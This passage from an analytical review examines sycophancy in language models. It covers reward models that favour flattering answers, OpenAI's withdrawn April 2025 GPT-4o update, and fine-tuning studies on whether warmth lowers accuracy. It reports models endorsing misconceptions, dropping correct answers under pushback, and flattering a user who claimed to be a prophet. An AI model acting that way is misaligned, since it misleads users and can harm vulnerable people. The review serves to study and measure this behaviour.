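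The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored an endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because the reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time.

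Five crowdworkers compared each pair of responses, one endorsing a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the people who held the mistaken belief. Their choices therefore reflect how hard it is to recognise a well-written falsehood, but not any pleasure users take in being told they are right.

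Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws (2.5 nats) made an earlier Claude model less likely to change its answers to suit a user's belief or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user liked it.

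The two procedures used different starting models and prompts, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than 32 draws can, so the comparison does not show why the results differed. It is still evidence against the idea that a reward model that somewhat favours sycophantic responses always makes a policy more sycophantic. Even a flawed reward model may reduce sycophancy if the starting policy is already very sycophantic.

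To test this directly, the team instructed the earlier Claude model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception (7.3 nats) and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Selection made the answers more truthful overall, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge picked a truthful answer whenever there was one. So for about half of these misconceptions, the pool contained a truthful answer but the reward model gave a sycophantic one a higher score.

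### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Crowdworkers are paid to judge conversations, whereas ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI added those users' ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), supervised fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, which combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

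Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably added to the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

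The earlier example of correctness and tone shows how a new signal could do this. In that example, correctness fell only if its correlation with tone was below −0.5. If a new signal doubled the weight on tone, the threshold would be −0.25, so a much milder conflict between pleasing users and being right would be enough to reduce correctness.

OpenAI's tests before release gave mixed signals:

- Offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
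- In an A/B test, where a small share of users received the new version, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

The numbers were favourable, but the testers had doubts. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

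The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". The model told the user that this was "incredibly powerful".

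The A/B test had a comparison group, but its measures were clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which track approval. Once everyone had the update, no comparison group remained. OpenAI published no figures for sycophancy or correctness, and it had changed several things at once, so its explanation of the cause is an informed guess. The incident shows that a model can do well on approval measures and still be worse in its developer's judgment. It doesn't establish over-optimisation in the strict sense, because a new mix of rewards can make a model worse without stronger optimisation. It also can't isolate the effect of a more pleasing tone, which the warmth experiments at Oxford were designed to measure.

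OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, more weight on hands-on testing, and a choice of default personalities. It said it would change how it uses feedback in training to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might discourage empty flattery, which users can tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user may stay satisfied with an answer they never discover is wrong.

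### Measurements since then

Sycophancy tests vary a good deal in what they measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers define sycophancy in practice, and pointed out that none of this research evaluates how people perceive the answers. For example, a test can measure how often a model abandons a correct answer without showing whether users would see that as flattery or ordinary politeness.

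In 2023, assistants very often abandoned correct answers when challenged. Sharma and colleagues told five commercial and open assistants that their answers didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4.

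Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families of open models to find the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. The checkpoints ranged from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released version. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

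This design compares successive versions of the same model, so it shows when a behaviour appears better than a product incident does. It is less good at showing why, because each stage changes many things at once. Base models have also had little training in conversation, so their low rates may partly mean that they do not respond to objections as an assistant would. The results come from open models, so they do not give rates for the commercial assistants that most people use.

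Preference training can make a model's tendency to give way to users much worse, as PPO did in the experiments of Beigi and colleagues. But Yao and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the supervised stage, which uses no reward model, and those models gave way too. A model can therefore learn this behaviour just by imitating example answers.

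## Experiments that train models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning to test whether a warmer tone reduces accuracy. Their training changed far fewer things at once than OpenAI's April 2025 update. A loss of accuracy here would be evidence that tone and correctness conflict within the model, which is one of the conditions that make a reward for tone harmful. It would not be over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the training maximised no proxy reward.

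### Rewriting replies to sound warmer

The Oxford team started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They removed explicit material, sorted the rest into six kinds (factual questions, requests for advice, refusals and so on) and drew equally from each. This gave 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the voice of a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the exact meaning and facts. The team compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could still contain a changed or softened claim.

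The team fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 32B and GPT-4o. An automatic warmth score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the main tests used the models after two passes. Human raters also found these models' answers warmer than the original models' answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues expected accuracy to fall because people who want to sound kind when they write often avoid contradicting the other person. A model that learns more of the kind phrasing may also learn the avoidance.

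The team tested this using questions with known answers. They took 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, which they reworded as questions about a relative). They took another 125, which they called Disinfo, from the MASK benchmark; these covered conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer against the correct one. On a sample of 235 answers, its marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

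The University of Oxford press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and presented the escape as something many people believe and declassified documents support.

The team also added context to the questions. The user could say they were happy, sad or angry, express closeness, deference or superiority towards the model, or describe high or low stakes. Counting the plain question, there were nine contexts. The team tested each with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The full analysis covers 439,792 marked answers.

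### How much accuracy fell

On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that controls for the model and the question set, the average rise was 7.43 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average relative increase was 60%.

The error rate rose by 11.9 percentage points when users said they were sad, but by only 5.2 points when they expressed admiration or deference, so not every social cue makes the problem worse. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

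The paper's abstract gives a different range, "+10 to +30 percentage points", and the University of Oxford made that range its first key finding. An average of 7.43 can't come from a set of rises that all lie between 10 and 30. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), contains a breakdown that resolves the conflict. These are the rises in error, in points, averaged over the four question sets:

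| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Five models, nine contexts and a false belief either present or absent give 90 combinations. The rise reached 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, and the largest rise was 27.5 points. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.43 points is the better summary for a plain question.

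The effect also varied widely between models. Llama-8B's error rate barely rose on plain questions but rose 13 points with sad users, whereas for GPT-4o the harm was the same or smaller when users were sad. The regression's very small p-values reflect hundreds of thousands of answers, but those answers come from only 1,625 questions and five models. If the five are treated as a sample of all language models, the 95% interval for the average rise in error rate is about 0 to 14 points on plain questions and about 3 to 20 points with sad users, so the evidence of harm is firmer for sad users.

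### Separating sycophancy from ordinary mistakes

A warm model that wrongly answers "London" after the user suggests London may be giving way to the user, or it may simply not know. To tell these apart, Ibrahim and colleagues put the same question to the same model with and without the false belief. The difference score is

error rate with the false belief − error rate without it.

A question that the model gets wrong both times adds equally to both error rates, so the difference between them reflects only the net number of answers that the belief turned from right to wrong.

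When the user added a false belief, the original Qwen-32B's error rate rose 3.8 points, from 17.3% to 21.1%, while the warm version's rose 7.3 points, from 27.0% to 34.3%. Warmth training therefore added 9.7 points of ordinary error and a further 3.5 points of sycophancy. With sad users, the increases were 4.8 points for the original model and 11.5 points for the warm one.

The 11-point figure also includes the general loss of accuracy. Across all contexts, warm models' error rates were 7.6 points higher than the originals' when users stated no belief, and 11.0 points higher when they stated a false one. Only the 3.4-point difference measures increased sycophancy.

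The effect on sycophancy is also less consistent than the effect on errors. On questions with no other context, the difference score rose for Llama-8B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, hardly changed for Llama-70B, and fell from 7.4 to 5.6 points for Mistral-Small. The warm Mistral-Small made many more mistakes than the original but was no more likely to adopt the user's mistakes.

### The four controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, and the Oxford team ran four checks for this.

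On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most warm models scored within about three points of the originals. The exception was Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. These results are evidence against general damage, but they don't rule out damage that appears only when a model answers in its own words. Mistral-Small kept its MMLU score of 70.5%, but its error rate on the free-text questions rose by 15 points.

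Response length explained little of the increase in errors. Answers from the warmth-trained models averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. In a regression that controlled for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

The third control was cold fine-tuning. GPT-4o rewrote the warm replies to be direct and unemotional, and the team trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the results. Compared with the original models, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. On plain questions, cold Qwen-32B lost 1.2 points of accuracy and cold Llama-70B gained 7.1. The cold replies were made from the warm ones, so any fact that the warm rewriting dropped would normally be missing from both. Lost facts are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the warm and cold models.

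The team did not make cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, so the largest loss on plain questions has no fine-tuning control. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because training was otherwise unstable. This lighter training could itself do less harm.

Finally, the team gave three original models the warm instructions as a system prompt, with no training. The preprint gives results for two of them. Qwen-32B became less accurate in all 18 conditions, by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 with a false belief. Llama-70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18, by 4.4 points on plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effect of prompting as smaller and less consistent than that of training, but for Llama-70B it was mostly in the opposite direction.

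The scoring may also have favoured the original models, because it leaves out refusals on all but the disinformation questions. The original Llama-8B refused about 5% of medical questions, and the warm version refused 0.4%. If the original tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, some of the warm model's extra errors are on questions the original avoided.

### Fine-tuning with no change of tone

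The cold control changes the tone too, in the opposite direction. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the warm model should also be compared with one trained on the same conversations with their original replies. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, whereas the tests ask single, precise questions. This mismatch, called distribution shift, could make any model trained on the chats worse at the tests, whatever its tone. If it causes the damage, comparing a warm model with one without this training would wrongly attribute the effects of the chats to warmth.

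Shi and colleagues rebuilt the Oxford dataset at almost ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. They kept the original replies in the first and rewrote them all with the Oxford team's warm prompt in the second. The third, which they call adaptive, used a direct tone for factual and technical questions, a firm one for correcting errors, a professional one for medical and other high-stakes topics, and a warm one for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version with the same settings: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

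The table gives the change in score, in points, from the same model before training. "Original" means training on the original replies.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
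| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

The first three tests also appear in the Oxford study. Training on warm replies lowered scores by an average of 5.9 points across those tests and all three models, close to the 7.3 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same tests. But training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on the adaptive ones by 5.8, so in these models the loss appears whether or not the replies are made warmer.

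Warm training raised the models' empathy scores on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions for which GPT-4o rated the empathy of each answer from 1 to 5. Llama rose from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek from 3.55 to 4.49. Training on the original replies lowered both models' scores. Shi and colleagues therefore made the models warmer without making them less accurate on average than the control, which is the strongest evidence against the Oxford interpretation.

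The individual figures are less certain than this average. On TriviaQA, warm Llama and warm Qwen3 each lost 4 points more than their controls, and warm DeepSeek lost 9 points less. With 500 questions and one training run per version, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The original replies are also an imperfect control, because a language model rewrote the warm replies but not the original ones. If the rewriting made some old ChatGPT answers clearer or better organised, it could have hidden a drop in scores caused by warmth.

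### Training on questions closer to the tests

If the mismatch between chats and tests causes the damage, training on data that resembles the tests should cause less of it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples, mostly from the training sets of benchmarks such as GSM8K and MedQA, along with counselling questions and prompts designed to invite sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a uniformly warm tone and another in tones that suited the topic.

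Uniform warmth now lowered average accuracy across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by only 0.6 points. The adaptive version lowered it by 1.9 points, so matching the tone to the question did not help with factual recall. A model can evidently train on thousands of warm answers and stay almost as accurate as before.

But this experiment changes more than the match between training and test. It uses less than a third as many examples, so the models had less opportunity to drift from their starting point. Some examples teach skills that the tests measure, which could offset a loss from warmth. It also has no neutral-tone version, the control that Shi and colleagues rightly said the Oxford study lacked. And the models may not have become much warmer. The CounselBench score rose by only 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, and fell by 0.39 for Qwen3, although the warm version nearly always scored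 highest on other empathy measures.

Uniform warmth did have a clear cost on MASK. In this version of the test, a prompt pushes the model to support a falsehood, for instance by asking for a persuasive article that the Moon landings were a hoax. A judge then checks whether the answer contradicts what the model otherwise states as its belief, and whether that belief is true. These are the honesty scores, in per cent:

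| Model | Before training | Chats, original | Chats, warm | Chats, adaptive | Test-like data, warm | Test-like data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 | 55 | 62 |

With the test-like data, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, by an average of 15 points, while the adaptive tone raised it by an average of 2. The adaptive version also scored higher than the uniform one in all three models trained on chats. Each score is based on only 125 prompts, but the adaptive version's advantage in all six comparisons is hard to dismiss.

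This fits badly with the claim in Shi and colleagues' abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause", but it doesn't establish the Oxford claim either. In the test-like data, GPT-4o wrote new answers for each tone, and a firm answer to a user's mistake probably contains a plainer correction than a warm one. The adaptive models may therefore have learned from the content of those answers as well as their tone. Among the models trained on chats, the warm versions were also more honest than those trained on the original replies.

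Shi and colleagues also tested whether emotional messages widen the accuracy gap between warm and original models, as sad messages did in the Oxford study. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions and gave them to Llama and DeepSeek before and after training on the test-like data. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the added sentences changed the gap by only about a point on average. The worst failure was on a set of medical reasoning questions, where the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support contacts instead of an answer. Warm training reduced that drop to 4 points.

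### Weighing the two claims

The two teams measured different things under similar names:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three of about 8 billion |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Training of open models | Two passes, about 200 updates | One pass, about 500 updates at twice the learning rate |
| Fine-tuning control | Cold replies, three larger models | Original replies, all three models |
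| TruthfulQA and MedQA | Free text, marked by GPT-4o | Multiple choice |
| TriviaQA | Free text, marked by GPT-4o | Exact match with the expected answer |
| Sycophancy | False beliefs about facts | Opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research |

The cold control is better evidence than Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, so the mismatch between those conversations and the tests can't alone explain why the warm models did worse. The tone of the replies, or something that changed with it, must have mattered.

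The cold control doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because a cold tone may itself change accuracy. Suppose the effects of fine-tuning on the chats and of the replies' tone add together. Cold Qwen-32B lost 1.2 points and warm Qwen-32B lost 9.7. If a cold tone has no effect, fine-tuning accounts for 1.2 points of the warm model's loss and warmth for 8.5. If fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 6 points and coldness raised it by 4.8, warmth accounts for only 3.7. For warmth to have no effect, coldness would have to add 8.5 points on plain questions and about 20 with sad users. An effect of 20 points from a terse style is implausible, but a smaller one isn't, since cold Llama-70B gained 7.1 points.

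The no-tone control measures the effect of fine-tuning without a change of tone, but Shi and colleagues made more than twice as many updates as Oxford, at twice the learning rate, so fine-tuning itself probably did more harm in their models. The near-constant MMLU scores of four of Oxford's models also suggest this. A 6-point loss from training on the original replies should therefore not simply be subtracted from Oxford's 7.43.

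The question format could also hide an effect. Oxford's warm models did worse when they wrote their own answers, where a friendly reply can drift into agreement or vagueness, but mostly kept their accuracy on multiple choice. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for two of the three shared datasets. Their exact-match scoring of TriviaQA could instead exaggerate an effect, because it can mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it in a chattier way.

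The reply is a weak test of the original claim about sycophancy. Before any training, Llama already chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 96.3% of the time, so training it to sound warmer could raise that rate only slightly. Most of those questions also have no agreed answer, whereas the Oxford measure counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

The teams disagree least about Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both tested. The Oxford team found that warmth training made it 0.3 points worse on plain questions. Shi and colleagues found that their warm version did less than 2 points worse than its control, averaged over the three shared sets. The Oxford team found a large loss for this model when users were sad, but Shi and colleagues did not test emotional messages on the models they had trained on chats. Nobody has yet compared warm and no-tone training under the condition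 where warmth appeared to do the most harm.

Together, the results support a narrower claim than either paper's headline. Warm training made some larger models less accurate than cold training did, especially with sad users, but part of the loss relative to the original models may come from fine-tuning on old chats. A warm tone doesn't inevitably reduce accuracy, since warm models trained on data similar to the test data lost almost no accuracy.

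### Related tests

Other methods of changing tone have also had mixed results. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs and requires no fine-tuning. Steering Llama 2 7B towards warmth raised its warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and barely changed its sycophancy score, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered sycophancy to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5. The two traits are clearly linked in this model, but the first result is weak evidence about whether warmth causes sycophancy, because warmth rose only slightly and sycophancy was already near its ceiling.

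The link also appears in current models when developers prioritise accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but in seven it also significantly increased failures to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. In a smaller test of four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. Prompting is a much lighter intervention than training, so these tests do not replicate either fine-tuning study.

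In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on examples of disagreeable users receiving warm, calming replies. The models resisted harmful requests better after this training than after training on generic warm rewrites, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the tone.

### A design that would decide the matter

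A decisive experiment would train each model on four versions of the same conversations: the original replies, a neutral paraphrase, a cold rewrite and a warm rewrite. One language model would produce all three rewrites, and people who did not know the purpose of the study would check a large sample for changed facts. The neutral paraphrase matters most because the same model rewrote it, as it did the warm version, but kept the original tone.

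The learning rate, number of updates and answer length would have to match across versions, and each version would need several training runs. The models should range from 8 billion to at least 70 billion parameters. Each would answer the same questions in free text and as multiple choice, with and without a sad message and a false belief.

The main result would be the difference between the warm and neutral versions. If distribution shift explains everything, both should score equally far below the untrained model, even when users are sad. If warmth causes the harm, the warm version should score lower than the neutral one, and the gap should widen when users are sad. Sycophancy requires the same comparison using the difference score, because more wrong answers alone would not show that the model had given in to the user.

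The number of test questions also matters. If two versions of a model differ in correctness on a fifth of the questions, a 500-question test measures the accuracy gap to within about 4 percentage points, and a 3,000-question test to within about 1.6. Repeating the experiment with training data that resembles the test questions would then show whether better examples remove a loss of accuracy caused by warmth or only one caused by fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' graded prompts and reinforcement learning run instead address how any loss changes as warmth increases.

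A first step requiring far fewer resources would be to train Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B on Oxford's 1,617 conversations with the original replies. Those two models account for most of the large losses, and neither has a control trained without changing the tone.

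## Whether correctness follows the same curve as tone is pushed further

Comparing a model before and after warmth training can show that accuracy fell, but not whether it falls steadily as the tone gets warmer, holds up until the tone is extreme, or rises first and then falls, as gold scores do under optimisation against a reward model. Distinguishing these patterns requires testing the same model at several strengths of tone, which few studies have done.

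### Five prompts of increasing warmth

Shi and colleagues ran their eleven tests on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B under five system prompts. The minimal prompt instructs the model to give direct, concise answers without emotional language. The light prompt allows an occasional "Good question!", and the moderate one instructs the model to show genuine concern in every response. The extreme prompt makes emotional connection the model's highest priority. The fifth is the close-friend prompt from the Oxford study.

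Scores in the tables are percentages, except for empathy, which is rated from 1 to 5 on CounselBench. Medical-o1 tests medical reasoning and HumanEval tests programming.

| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | Light | Moderate | Extreme | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.67 | 3.91 | 4.18 | 4.73 | 4.34 |
| GSM8K | 91.5 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
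| TruthfulQA | 82.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| Medical-o1 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| HumanEval | 68.7 | 67.1 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| MASK honesty | 12.0 | 21.6 | 33.6 | 51.2 | 44.0 |

| Llama-3.1-8B | Minimal | Light | Moderate | Extreme | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.47 | 3.75 | 4.04 | 4.69 | 4.67 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 64.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
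| TruthfulQA | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 57.9 |
| Medical-o1 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 33.7 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 43.1 | 45.3 | 47.4 | 51.8 | 56.1 |
| MASK honesty | 50.4 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 38.4 |

GPT-4o-mini got worse at mathematics with each successive prompt. With 1,319 questions, the total loss of 6.9 points is far too large to be due to chance, although any single drop could be. Its TriviaQA score stayed within two points across the first four prompts and then dropped by ten. MASK honesty rose steeply before slipping at the end. Safe responses to harmful requests rose from 77% to 88% under the extreme prompt. The warmer prompts may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse to write persuasive falsehoods, without improving its knowledge.

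Llama followed different curves. Its TruthfulQA and Medical-o1 scores stayed fairly steady at first, then fell faster and faster. Medical-o1 ended at half its starting level. The mathematics score hardly changed over the first four prompts, apart from a small rise at the second, then jumped by 26 points at the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed prompt helped a weaker model organise its reasoning, but they did not test an equally long prompt with a neutral tone.

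### What else differs between the prompts

The fifth prompt differs from the fourth in more than strength. It is more than twice as long and includes instructions to use contractions, conversational asides and the word "we", so it affects how the model phrases a fact as well as how caring it sounds. Rephrasing alone can lower the TriviaQA score, because answers are scored by exact match. The fifth prompt is milder than the fourth in one respect, because its instructions limit the change to style and do not rank emotional connection above everything else.

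The empathy ratings also place the Oxford prompt lower, between the moderate and extreme prompts on GPT-4o-mini. In that order, the TriviaQA score falls from 74% to 62% and then rises to 72%, which is not a threshold in warmth. MASK honesty now rises at every step. On Llama, the last two prompts have almost the same empathy rating, but their Medical-o1 scores differ by 12 points. Something other than measured warmth must account for most of that difference.

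The first three prompts tell the model to be accurate, but the last two don't. Llama's TruthfulQA score starts to fall just where that instruction disappears, so the missing instruction, the added warmth or both could have caused the fall.

Even if a series of prompts differed only in warmth, we could rank them but wouldn't know how far apart to plot them. GPT-4o-mini's decline in mathematics looks like a straight line when the prompts are evenly spaced. On the empathy scale, the gaps between the first four prompts are 0.24, 0.27 and 0.55. With that spacing, the loss per point of empathy shrinks from about 8 percentage points to 3, so the decline appears to level off. Changing the distances between prompts can't create or remove a hump in the curve, but changing their order can.

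Shi and colleagues also tried three prompts that make warmth conditional on the situation or secondary to accuracy. With the prompt that reserves warmth for emotional topics, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.4% on GSM8K and 74.6% on TriviaQA. But its empathy rating was 3.35, lower than with the minimal prompt, so this result doesn't show that a model can be made warmer without losing accuracy. The other two prompts had empathy ratings of about 3.79 and GSM8K scores of 88.6% and 90.1%. Interpolating between the minimal and light prompts gives a GSM8K score of 90.6% at that level of empathy. The instructions to put accuracy first therefore didn't protect performance in mathematics, though they did raise the TruthfulQA score to 85.3%.

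### One training run with an empathy reward

Prompting applies no optimisation pressure, so the closest parallel to the reward-model experiments is a run in which Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an empathy reward. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and sampled eight answers per prompt. Each of the 3,000 prompts contained an emotional message from a user with a described personality and situation. The model wrote a short analysis of how the user felt, then a reply.

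A 9-billion-parameter judge model scored whether the analysis captured the user's perspective, how warmly and well the reply communicated, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which stays low if any one of them is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, for example, average 0.75 but have a harmonic mean of 0.5.

The full reward also included a penalty for replies over 768 tokens and, at half weight, the judge's rating of qualities such as clarity, objectivity and accuracy. The judge had no reference answers, so it could reward a reply for seeming accurate. The KL penalty was 0.01 per nat.

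After 500 steps, the empathy rating on CounselBench had risen from 3.59 to 3.92. The TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and the MASK honesty score from 26% to 20%. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA didn't change, while HumanEval rose 4 points and MedQA rose 2. The drop in MASK honesty is seven or eight answers out of 125, which could easily be chance. The drop on TriviaQA is about twice its standard error.

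Shi and colleagues report results only for the starting model and step 500, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. Factual recall could have fallen from the first step, or risen and then fallen. The run also lacks the kind of control they had found missing from the Oxford study. Training on emotional conversations with a reward unrelated to empathy might have lowered TriviaQA scores just as much. They also tested both models under the minimal prompt, which forbids emotional language, so the tests may have hidden some of the change in tone and any errors that came with it.

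### Checkpoints from the Oxford study

Ibrahim and colleagues could plot a better accuracy curve from the checkpoints they have already saved. They trained their four open models for ten epochs (passes through the data) and saved checkpoints after epochs 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For the warm GPT-4o, they saved checkpoints after epochs 1, 2, 6 and 10. The published article compares accuracy only at the start and after epoch 2.

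Measured warmth levelled off after epoch 2, so if warmth itself causes the errors, accuracy should level off there too. If accuracy kept falling until epoch 10, the later decline would have to come from something else, such as overfitting or drift from the original model. The warmth score could also miss real changes in tone after epoch 2, so people would need to rate the tone of the later answers.

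The cold versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B used the same training settings as the warm ones, so comparing warm and cold models after the same number of epochs would show when their accuracy began to diverge. If the cold checkpoints still exist, this would require no new training, only each checkpoint's answers to the 1,625 questions.

### Steering at graded strengths

Researchers can control the strength of a tone numerically by scaling a steering vector that they add to the model's activations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector on 15,896 examples that contrasted replies seeking a relationship with the user and replies avoiding one. Relationship-seeking replies were warm, but they also included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The team added the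 vector to Llama-3.1-70B at seven strengths, from −1.5 (the most distant) to +1.5 (the most relationship-seeking), and ran twelve benchmarks at each.

Between −1 and +1, most benchmark scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. Performance got worse at both −1.5 and +1.5, but sycophancy rose steadily from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Agreement on the opinion test that Shi and colleagues used barely changed with warmer prompts, but it was already near its ceiling.

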